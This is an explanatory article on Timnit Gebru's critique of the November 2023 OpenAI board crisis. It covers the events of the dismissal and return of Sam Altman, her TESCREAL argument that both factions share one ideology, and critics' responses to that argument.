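# Timnit Gebru on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

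## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who is Timnit Gebru?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The board crisis began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors revolted, and the crisis ended late the following Tuesday, when the company agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board.

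Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of the race to build AGI, commented briefly on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023. Much of the press described a clash between people afraid of what advanced AI might do and people eager to build it quickly, but Gebru holds that both groups came out of a single ideological movement.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Funders had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Computing power soon cost more than they had planned for. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company that would sit under the nonprofit and take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could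 receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission first, even if it cost them their whole financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The duty to the mission was contractual, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring plans, traces it to the company's operating agreement.

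OpenAI's mission is set out in its Charter, a statement of principles that says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to trying to build it safely. It also makes the unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to AGI first.

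Microsoft was by far OpenAI's largest backer and had pledged as much as $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. They still had leverage because OpenAI needed their capital and ran its systems on Microsoft's computers.

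The board had eight members in March 2019. By November 2023, departures had reduced it to six: three OpenAI executives and three outside directors. Decisions required a simple majority, so four directors could remove a chief executive. Because the move was against Altman and Brockman, all four other directors had to support it.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | On 17 November | Seat on the new board |
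|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his post and his seat | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Lost the chair and his seat, then quit the company | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Removed Altman | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Removed Altman | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Removed Altman | No |
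| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Removed Altman | No |

### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. It said that the board had conducted a review and concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The directors gave no example, and people have argued ever since about what the phrase referred to. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair at a meeting he had not known was taking place. According to the announcement he would stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

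Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly learned of the decision one minute before the public did. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), published that day, he promised to stand by the partnership and by "Mira and the team", without mentioning Altman.

Negotiations lasted all weekend. Murati pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles, and on Sunday 19 November Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters. That night the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear was the third person to run OpenAI in three days. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft was ready to hire any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

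That offer gave force to a letter circulated among staff on Monday 20 November. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people had signed at first, and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cites people with direct knowledge who put the count at 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

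In their letter, the staff alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This account comes from the board's opponents. But a board with a duty to humanity could hold that view without contradiction, and the Charter already described a case in which OpenAI would stop competing.

Sutskever was among those who signed. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote that Monday, and he promised to do all he could to reunite the company. After he changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held out, while investors looked into suing them.

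Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, would join it. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, would stay.

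Altman formally returned as CEO, with a new board, on 29 November, according to Crouse (2023) in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains messages to staff from Altman and Taylor that set out the terms. Murati went back to her old job and Brockman to the company's leadership. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened, for which they later chose the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the review concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he regained a seat on the board.

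Both sides described their purpose in nearly the same words. When the old board dismissed Altman, it said it was fully committed to ensuring that AGI "benefits all humanity". Altman, on his return, said he looked forward to "finishing the job of building beneficial AGI". Gebru questions whether anyone should build AGI at all, which neither side did in these statements.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a new structure in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The Foundation still appoints the corporation's directors, but investors now hold ordinary shares without the old cap on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman among the Foundation's directors and no longer lists Summers.

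### Timnit Gebru

Gebru earned her doctorate at Stanford University and then studied algorithmic bias as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. According to MIT Technology Review, which interviewed her in December 2020, she is known for work that exposed discrimination by AI systems and for methods of documenting and auditing those systems. In 2016 she co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. She later joined Google and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team grew to about twelve people.

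Her time there ended in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system, trained on enormous amounts of text, that would later power ChatGPT. Gebru had written it with several others, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. According to Gebru, a Google vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told the team shortly before Thanksgiving 2020 that they had to retract it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, said in an email that the paper had gaps and left out relevant literature. Gebru answered that it cited 128 works and that she and her co-authors had sought comments widely, including from people who build such models and people likely to disagree.

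Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to whatever objections she could piece together, and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied the following Monday by asking for confirmation that the authors had either withdrawn the paper or taken their names off it. On 2 December Gebru tweeted that Google had "immediately fired" her. The details of these exchanges come from Gebru's interview, on which Google declined to comment, though MIT Technology Review also wrote that the company had forced her out. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against her dismissal.

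In the interview, three years before the board crisis, Gebru also drew lessons from the episode. She wanted more research that depended on neither corporations nor the military, and she saw no reason to keep believing that technology companies would regulate themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit board was an elaborate attempt at self-regulation, so her distrust of such arrangements was on record before this one broke down.

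On the first anniversary of her exit, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research free of the large technology companies and rooted in the communities that AI affects. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) reports that it began with $3.7 million. Its funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. "AI needs to be brought back down to earth," she said in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), arguing that people had come to treat it as superhuman, inevitable and beyond their control. Her objection to AGI is similar. She works on harms that existing systems do to identifiable people, and she distrusts talk of future machines that draws attention away from those harms.

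### The movements in the argument

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from AI, and EA groups began funding research on those risks long before large language models were widely available. Two of the directors who removed Altman, Toner and McCauley, had worked in the movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

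Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They may think that reducing this risk even slightly matters more than relieving a large present harm, because so many future lives depend on it.

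TESCREAL is an acronym that Gebru coined with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, in 2023 according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*. It joins EA and longtermism to five other schools of thought:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, for instance by giving them indefinitely long lives
- extropianism, an early and strongly optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will surpass human intelligence and transform the world
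- cosmism, which looks to a future in which humanity merges with its technology and spreads through space
- rationalism, here the name of a largely online community that tries to reason better and worries a good deal about AI

Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle. Critics such as Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubt that the label explains much.

Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), which has no letter in the acronym, want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose those who would slow it down. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", launched the movement in May 2022. Its founders claimed a basis in physics, starting from the idea that life arose because matter organises itself to capture energy. The name plays on effective altruism. Few people outside Silicon Valley had heard the name until Altman's dismissal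 and return made it widely known, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

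## What did Gebru say during and after the crisis?

Gebru is known to have written two social media posts about the crisis in November 2023, both about Altman's standing in the technology world. She made her remarks about the ideology behind the race to AGI on other occasions, and only some of them mention Altman.

### Two posts in November 2023

When news of Altman's dismissal broke, Gebru asked on the social network Mastodon what he had done for the board to remove him so publicly. She also called him one more Silicon Valley figure "propped up by every major establishment", and included journalists in that establishment.

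The question was fair, because boards often let a chief executive leave with polite thanks, but OpenAI's had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. Gebru later shared a Washington Post report that partly answered it, describing complaints about Altman's behaviour that had reached the directors.

In her other post, on X, Gebru replied to a headline that began "What If Sam Altman Were A Black Woman?" According to Black Enterprise's *‘What If Sam Altman Was A Black Woman’ Debate*, she wrote that "the dude who fired me", whom she did not name, had been talking about the "small research community" and "empathy for his colleagues", "so we know the answer".

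Gebru's point was that a man who had pushed her out of Google was now speaking warmly about fellow feeling among AI researchers, apparently because of the events at OpenAI. She had belonged to that community too, and she implies that he showed her no such warmth in 2020. She took the contrast as a sign of how the industry would have treated a Black woman in Altman's place.

### How far her dismissal resembles Altman's

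Black Enterprise extended the comparison to the two companies' employees. It noted that Google employees did not leave en masse after Gebru's exit or threaten to bring down the company, and that she had no job at Microsoft to go to. Bias is only one possible explanation for the difference, since Gebru co-led one small research team while Altman ran a whole company.

OpenAI's staff also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at almost $90 billion, more than three times its valuation that April. Altman's departure put the sale at risk. Google's employees had no comparable financial reason to fight for Gebru and no job offer like Microsoft's.

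Gebru's colleagues also spoke up. The 2,600 Google employees who signed the petition for her outnumbered the signatories of the OpenAI letter by more than three to one, but they were a small fraction of a workforce of well over 100,000, whereas almost everyone at OpenAI signed its letter. The OpenAI letter was also an ultimatum rather than a protest like the Google petition, and its signatories had jobs available elsewhere.

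Gebru's own point is narrower, and some of these objections don't refute it. Expressing sympathy is easy, and a share sale at OpenAI doesn't explain why someone who had fired her at Google would sympathize with people there. But he was directly involved in her dismissal and not in Altman's. Managers in a disputed dismissal usually choose their words carefully, often on legal advice, and can speak more generously about a dismissal they had no part in.

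Her account of 2020 also helps explain the post. Gebru writes in her Mastodon profile that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and for "raising awareness about workplace discrimination". Her managers' stated objections were to the quality of the paper. If she is right about the second reason, discrimination was already part of her dispute with Google, and her answer on X drew on direct experience. But one person's experience cannot establish what OpenAI's staff or investors would have done for a different chief executive.

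### Kimberly Bryant

Black Enterprise proposed Kimberly Bryant as a closer parallel. She founded Black Girls CODE, a nonprofit that teaches programming and other technical skills to girls of colour. Like Altman, Bryant ran an organisation she had helped to create, and fellow directors who had questioned her conduct removed her from both her post and the board.

According to Atlanta Black Star's *Black Girls CODE Fired Its CEO* (2022), the board suspended Bryant in December 2021. The board disabled her email and put her on paid leave while it reviewed complaints that she had misgendered an employee and created a toxic work environment. The review took eight months and, by Bryant's account, cost the nonprofit nearly $2 million in legal fees. She sued over the suspension. The board removed her on 12 August 2022, and she amended the lawsuit to include her removal.

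Bryant alleges in her lawsuit that the investigator told the board, on the day it removed her, that no witness had substantiated the claims against her. If so, she lost her position the same day an investigation cleared her, while Altman was back in charge before any outside investigation had begun. Her account comes from a legal complaint, though, and she was in open conflict with the organisation, which accused her of hijacking its website and publishing false and misleading statements there.

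Bryant drew the comparison when she told TechCrunch that Black women who found companies "rarely enjoy such overwhelming support" and that recovering from a setback can be exceptionally hard for them. She blamed the industry's habit of reproducing one model of the successful chief executive, which she called the "white male wonderboy".

Bryant's case matches Altman's better than Gebru's does, because Bryant and Altman were both founders removed by nonprofit boards. But Bryant had less leverage than Altman, since Black Girls CODE had no $13 billion backer and no employees waiting to sell shares. She could not have used the pressure that restored him even if her staff had wanted her back. Her remark about the favoured type of chief executive also raises the fair question of who gets to build an organisation with that kind of backing.

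### Criticism of the new board

The deal that brought Altman back removed both women who had voted to dismiss him and left OpenAI with a board of three white men. *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* (Adamczyk and Abrams, 2023) collected reactions from X. Emily Bell of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism joked that humanity's future would be "in the most ethical of man hands". Ashley Mayer, a venture capitalist, was glad for the employees but uneasy about who would now ensure that AI "benefits all of humanity".

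Neither remark is Gebru's, and she is not known to have commented on the make-up of the new board that month. Other people brought her name into the discussion. Forbes, for instance, listed her among ten women OpenAI should consider as directors. MacLellan (2023), in *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board*, reported that several leading women in AI had told WIRED they would refuse a seat for fear of tokenism. MacLellan names none of them, so her report gives no grounds for attributing that view to Gebru.

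The case for a more varied board rested partly on OpenAI's structure. Adamczyk and Abrams pointed out that the directors had unusual power over the company and that AI systems can reproduce the biases of the people who make them. Musk replied on X that what mattered was finding directors who understood AI and would stand up to Altman. The two aims are compatible. The old board, which included two women, stood up to Altman and lost, so it is an awkward example for either side.

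OpenAI accepted the criticism, at least in public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI says Bret, Larry and Adam will work hard* quotes Altman's promise of "a board of diverse perspectives". According to The Hub News, Congressional Black Caucus members Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee pressed the company in late December to move quickly, and OpenAI answered that it was working with a search firm. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that by March 2024 the newly recruited directors were all women.

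That answered the complaint about gender, but it would not have met Gebru's larger objection to building AGI, a goal that a more diverse board could pursue just as readily. Toner and McCauley, the women whose removal the critics noticed, had worked in effective altruism, one of the movements Gebru opposes.

### "They're all in the same family"

Gebru is not known to have described the directors and Altman's supporters as part of one movement during the week of the crisis. Torres came closer when telling Business Insider that "these people" were preoccupied with science-fiction fantasies in which AGI either brings utopia or annihilates humanity, while others were "getting trampled in the march of so-called progress". That description could cover both sides, but it is unclear from the quotation, as Black Enterprise gives it, whom Torres meant.

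The reading attributed to her therefore rests on what she said at other times, in a 2023 discussion for the news site Truthdig, in the TESCREAL paper she wrote with Torres, and in a podcast recorded on 1 April 2024. In the podcast, an episode of DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, she and her colleague Alex Hanna went through a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published in autumn 2023, shortly before the crisis. In it, Andreessen calls for AI with as few limits as possible, counts talk of existential risk among his enemies, and lists the founder of e/acc, "Beff Jezos", among his "patron saints".

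Gebru described the argument between Andreessen and the people he attacked as infighting in "a family that I just don't want to be close to", and denied that they were opposites. She put Andreessen on one side and, on the other, the people who warn that AI might kill everyone and want to pause it. She named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among the latter, and said they "cycle between utopia and apocalypse" and happened to be in an apocalyptic phase. She expected the two sides to talk it over at a party and shake hands over a few million dollars. She added that Andreessen was not even addressing critics like her.

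Gebru mentioned Altman when she explained the origin of the acronym TESCREAL. She and Torres had set out to write about AGI and eugenics (the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children), which she regards as the root of transhumanism. The draft became unwieldy because they had to keep reminding readers what each person believed, and when. She gave the example of Altman, who she said "used to be kind of an effective altruist" but had since begun to talk about the cosmos. Torres suggested defining the whole bundle of ideologies first. In the same conversation, Gebru acknowledged that not everyone fits neatly into one of the seven ideologies, but said that people who don't are still "around them all the time".

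Her account of the board crisis has to be inferred from these remarks. If accelerationists and people worried about existential risk belong to one family, and if Altman has moved between groups within it, then his clash with directors who had worked in effective altruism looks like a dispute inside that family. Gebru supplied the premises, but the podcast was about Andreessen, who was not a party to the dispute at OpenAI. Her description of Altman as having been "kind of" an effective altruist is also loose, since it could mean that he once shared the movement's beliefs or only that he knew people in it.

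### Later remarks and a forthcoming book

Gebru returned to the subject of OpenAI's board on 29 June 2025, when she posted about Summers's past statements and his seat on the board, according to Blockchain.News. This criticism of the post-crisis board concerned one director's record and came more than eighteen months after his appointment.

Others had raised Summers's record as soon as he was chosen. Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* (2023) cited a speech he gave at Harvard suggesting that men could vastly outnumber women among those with the greatest aptitude for science, his opposition to aggressive U.S. carbon emissions targets, and his reported friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, said that nothing better showed OpenAI to be "unserious about the interests of humanity" than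 the choice of Summers.

Summers left the board in November 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal from public roles. Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that he left because of his ties to Epstein. His views on women and the environment, which had troubled critics two years earlier, were not the cause.

Gebru's book *Deep Unlearning*, part memoir and part manifesto, is due from Simon & Schuster on 16 February 2027. It follows her from her flight from the Ethiopian-Eritrean war through Apple, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. The publisher says the book is "as much about ideology as it is about technology" and recounts how "destructive ideologies and outsized egos" have done damage through technology. The publisher's description does not mention the board crisis.

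## Why does Gebru place both sides in one movement, and is she right?

Gebru had worked out most of her argument before the board crisis. She set it out in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres. It probably took place in the summer of 2023, since she mentions OpenAI's July withdrawal of its tool for detecting AI-written text. Their joint paper on the TESCREAL bundle appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, five months after Altman's return. Both are attempts to explain the race to build AGI, not the fight over Altman.

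Her suspicion of EA is much older. More than ten years earlier, she told Torres, someone had described the movement to her as using data to give money away efficiently, and she disliked how abstract that sounded. Later an acquaintance told her about an EA conference where the investor Peter Thiel had named AI as the most important thing to work on, and explained why with the longtermist argument about future lives. Gebru thought the argument was ridiculous, but she could ignore it while its supporters were on the fringe of AI research. By 2023 they were founding and funding some of the field's leading companies, and she felt they were keeping her from doing her job.

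### Hope and fear about the same machine

Gebru calls the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction "two sides of the same coin", arguing that both assume AGI is coming and will decide humanity's future. In both cases, a small group gives itself the job of saving everyone else, either by building AGI or by guarding against an AGI that kills everyone.

In the same conversation, Torres described the split more exactly, saying that accelerationists and "doomers" both imagine people becoming digital, living forever and settling space, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru suggested that the acronym might need to include e/acc. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

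Public statements from the industry give this some support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares OpenAI's talk of navigating "massive risks" on the way to AGI with Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down would cost lives and be "a form of murder". Both presented the development of AI as a moral duty, though only OpenAI was cautious about it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has complained of AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". His complaint is close to Gebru's, but *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that he then makes the same kind of prophecy at length.

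The *First Monday* paper adds a history, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, press investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They trace the seven schools back through transhumanism to eugenics, and find the old preoccupation with IQ and some openly discriminatory remarks among prominent members today. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that she had expected only a loose connection between AGI and eugenics, but changed her mind when she read Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of AGI who wanted to use it to create beings that were no longer human.

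This history has little bearing on the board crisis. It may explain where the ambition to build a superior intelligence came from, but it is not evidence that Altman or any director held a eugenicist's views. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone working towards AGI subscribes to the bundle, and claim only that its ideologies drive the race to build it.

Another of the paper's arguments doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, engineers can evaluate a system built for specific applications but cannot adequately test an undefined one for safety. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the companies building AGI have no agreed definition of it. If Gebru and Torres are right, OpenAI's directors and Altman were fighting over who should supervise a project that nobody could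 make safe. Developers do test general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons. These tests are useful, but they don't show that a system is safe for every purpose.

### Alarm that leads to new companies

Gebru also says that every few years, alarm about one AGI company leads to the founding of another. DeepMind came first, with AGI as its explicit goal and money from Musk and Thiel. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then described utopia if such a project succeeded and apocalypse if it failed. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others started OpenAI as the safer alternative. Some OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because, by Gebru's account, they thought OpenAI was not close enough to EA. Much of Anthropic's early money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor later convicted of fraud.

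Gebru says the latest turn began when OpenAI became dependent on Microsoft. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed it and then launched his own AGI company, xAI. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. When an audience member called Musk inconsistent, Gebru disagreed. She thinks he warns of an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company.

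Some details of Gebru's account are inaccurate. She said Musk announced xAI the day after the letter, but he announced it in July 2023, more than three months later. He had registered the company that March, though, before the letter became public, which supports her argument at least as well. Bankman-Fried's money bought shares in Anthropic and was not a donation.

The cycle is real, in that the same few people and funders keep turning up, but it is harder to say what it proves. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates the argument and holds that fear of an apocalypse has made members of the bundle want to build AGI first. The fear may still be sincere, because anyone who believes that AGI is both dangerous and inevitable has a reason to want a careful company to build it before a careless one does. Gebru disputes that AGI is inevitable, since each new company makes the race more crowded and AGI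 seem harder to avoid.

Gebru described the cycle before the crisis, so the events at OpenAI offer a modest test of it. Sutskever fits very well. He voted to remove Altman, left OpenAI in 2024, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which is named for its aim. Toner and McCauley don't fit, because neither went on to found an AGI company. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* lists her as executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the research centre where she already worked. Microsoft's offer to Altman and Brockman would also have produced another AI laboratory, but they had not raised an alarm about OpenAI.

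### Harms that neither side raised

Gebru is angriest about the effect on people whom AI already harms. She told the Truthdig audience that while OpenAI's leaders wrote about utopia, workers in Kenya were filtering ChatGPT's output, and one of them said he had lost his family because of the state that five months of this work left him in. She accused the company of stealing artists' work to train systems that would replace them. A student had written to her institute after being falsely accused of passing off machine-written text as original work. She noted that OpenAI had heavily publicized its systems' abilities but said little about withdrawing its unreliable detector for machine-written text.

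She believes that talk of the far future makes such harms look trivial. CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and Sutskever's former teacher, about the concerns that had led to her losing her job at Google. By her account, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She also thinks the outlook suits billionaires, because it gives them the task of saving humanity rather than giving up their wealth or treating their workers better.

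Gebru had made a similar complaint about the pause letter, which cited the paper that led to her departure from Google. She and three co-authors answered the letter on 31 March 2023. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Axbom (2023) quotes their description of the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation whose vision includes "radically enhanced posthumans" and the colonisation of space. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency and exploitative labour practices.

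The board crisis supports her on this point. Neither the directors' announcement nor the staff's letter mentioned data workers, artists or people whom AI systems had misjudged. A board wouldn't normally discuss such things in a dismissal notice, and the omission doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI cared. But the outcome was unlikely to change anything for the people Gebru had in mind.

It is less certain whether concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms. Brennan points out that large EA funders divide their money between present and future people, and that some people who work to prevent engineered pandemics also donate to buy malaria nets. That answers the charge that the movement ignores people alive today, but it doesn't quite address Gebru's complaint, which is about harm done by the AI companies that some of the same funders helped to establish.

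### How close were the directors and Altman to effective altruism?

People can be tied to the movement in different ways, by working for it, receiving its money or sharing its beliefs, and the people in the dispute varied widely in how strongly they had each tie.

Toner's career shows a long association with EA and a serious interest in AI risk, but not a belief in an AGI utopia. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in EA, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. According to Wikipedia's article *Helen Toner*, Open Philanthropy established CSET with a grant of $55 million over five years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the funder, invited her to take over his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021. In announcing her appointment, OpenAI (2021) quoted Brockman, whom she voted to remove as chairman two years later, praising her "deep thinking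 around the long-term risks and effects of AI".

McCauley's tie to effective altruism was at least as formal. She was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, from 2021 until early 2024, so she was helping to govern one of the movement's main institutions when she voted to remove Altman. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, also lists both women at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose donors include Open Philanthropy.

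Gebru placed Sutskever in the bundle in the Truthdig conversation, months before he voted to remove Altman. She also mentioned the large group OpenAI had just announced to work on keeping AGI under control, which Sutskever helped lead. This evidence concerns his beliefs, since he had no known position in an EA organisation. It is also compatible with his change of sides during the crisis, because he could want OpenAI to build AGI safely and still be horrified that it might collapse.

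The case for counting D'Angelo as part of EA is weak. Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley* reproduces a passage from Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to EA, saying that he had never explicitly identified with EA or the movement concerned about AI risk. Only two of the four board members who voted against Altman had a clear institutional tie to EA, so calling the four an EA faction is misleading. EA's sympathisers were also not all on the losing side. The same passage quotes Summers, one of the new directors, as saying that he believes in effective altruism, although he did not seem especially worried about AI.

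Altman shared some of the movement's beliefs but rejected its label. In May 2023 he and Sutskever both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman was also a director when Toner and McCauley joined the board. Yet in 2022 he had called EA an "incredibly flawed movement". According to Jaiswal, the *First Monday* paper places Altman in more than one part of the bundle and lists him among figures who subscribe to its ideologies or share its vision of the future. The latter fits him better, but it would also fit many technology executives with no connection to EA.

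The rest of Altman's side is even harder to place in this movement. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had so much money at stake that they didn't need a philosophy of the far future to want the company to survive. Gebru's claim fits OpenAI's leaders reasonably well, but it fits poorly with the employees and Microsoft, whose pressure decided the outcome.

### Does the bundle explain too much?

Brennan accepts part of what Gebru and Torres say. Although Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree, both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing until someone has to explain their shared belief in elections and free speech to a medieval peasant.

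The argument goes wrong when it treats shared assumptions as a shared creed. Brennan's criticism, aimed mainly at Torres, is that accepting one of the seven ideas doesn't commit anyone to the others. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. The worry doesn't require longtermism either, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years can object on behalf of people already alive.

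James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the political left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the acronym hides, and that grouping them together resembles a conspiracy theory. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is friendly to transhumanism. He and Sennesh returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Calling the grouping a conspiracy theory goes too far, because the overlaps in jobs, funding and conferences are mostly public. But their point about internal disagreement is a good one. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the bundle as "distinct but overlapping communities", which fits OpenAI's board better than calling it a single movement.

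Gebru's argument is also weak in how it treats converts. She told Torres that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, had never been part of the bundle, and that he became a full-blown "doomer" after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. She took this as a sign that the movement works like a secular religion. But he might have found the arguments convincing. If every scientist who starts to worry counts as a convert, there is no room for one who was persuaded by the evidence. AI has also improved enough since 2023 that many people outside all seven schools take the possibility of AGI seriously.

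A shared background also cannot explain why the two sides fought. Toner said at the time that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, and any director could have given that reason, whatever their philosophy. Gebru could reply that her claim is about whether OpenAI should be trying to build AGI at all, which neither side questioned, and not about what set off the dismissal.

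That reply saves the argument but narrows it. People who join the board of a company whose Charter commits it to building AGI have presumably accepted that goal, so their agreement on it is weak evidence of a common ideology. Gebru could answer that the movement gave the company its goal, and the history of OpenAI's founders and funders lends her some support. Even so, if the staff's letter is accurate, the directors were willing to let OpenAI be destroyed for the sake of its mission. Altman was not, and that difference is considerable for anyone who wants the race to AGI to stop.

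## How does her reading compare with other accounts of the crisis?

Gebru's argument is about where OpenAI's goal came from. Journalists, lawyers and the former directors have mostly asked the narrower questions of why the board dismissed Altman and how he came back within five days. They have far more evidence now than in 2023, much of it from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's mission.

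### Effective altruists against accelerationists

The account most readers saw that month was that cautious effective altruists on the board had turned against a chief executive who wanted to move fast. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave an early version in The Atlantic. In *A tale of two camps*, Goudarzi (2023) quotes them describing a power struggle between OpenAI's "two ideological extremes", one excited by rapid commercial growth and the other afraid that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

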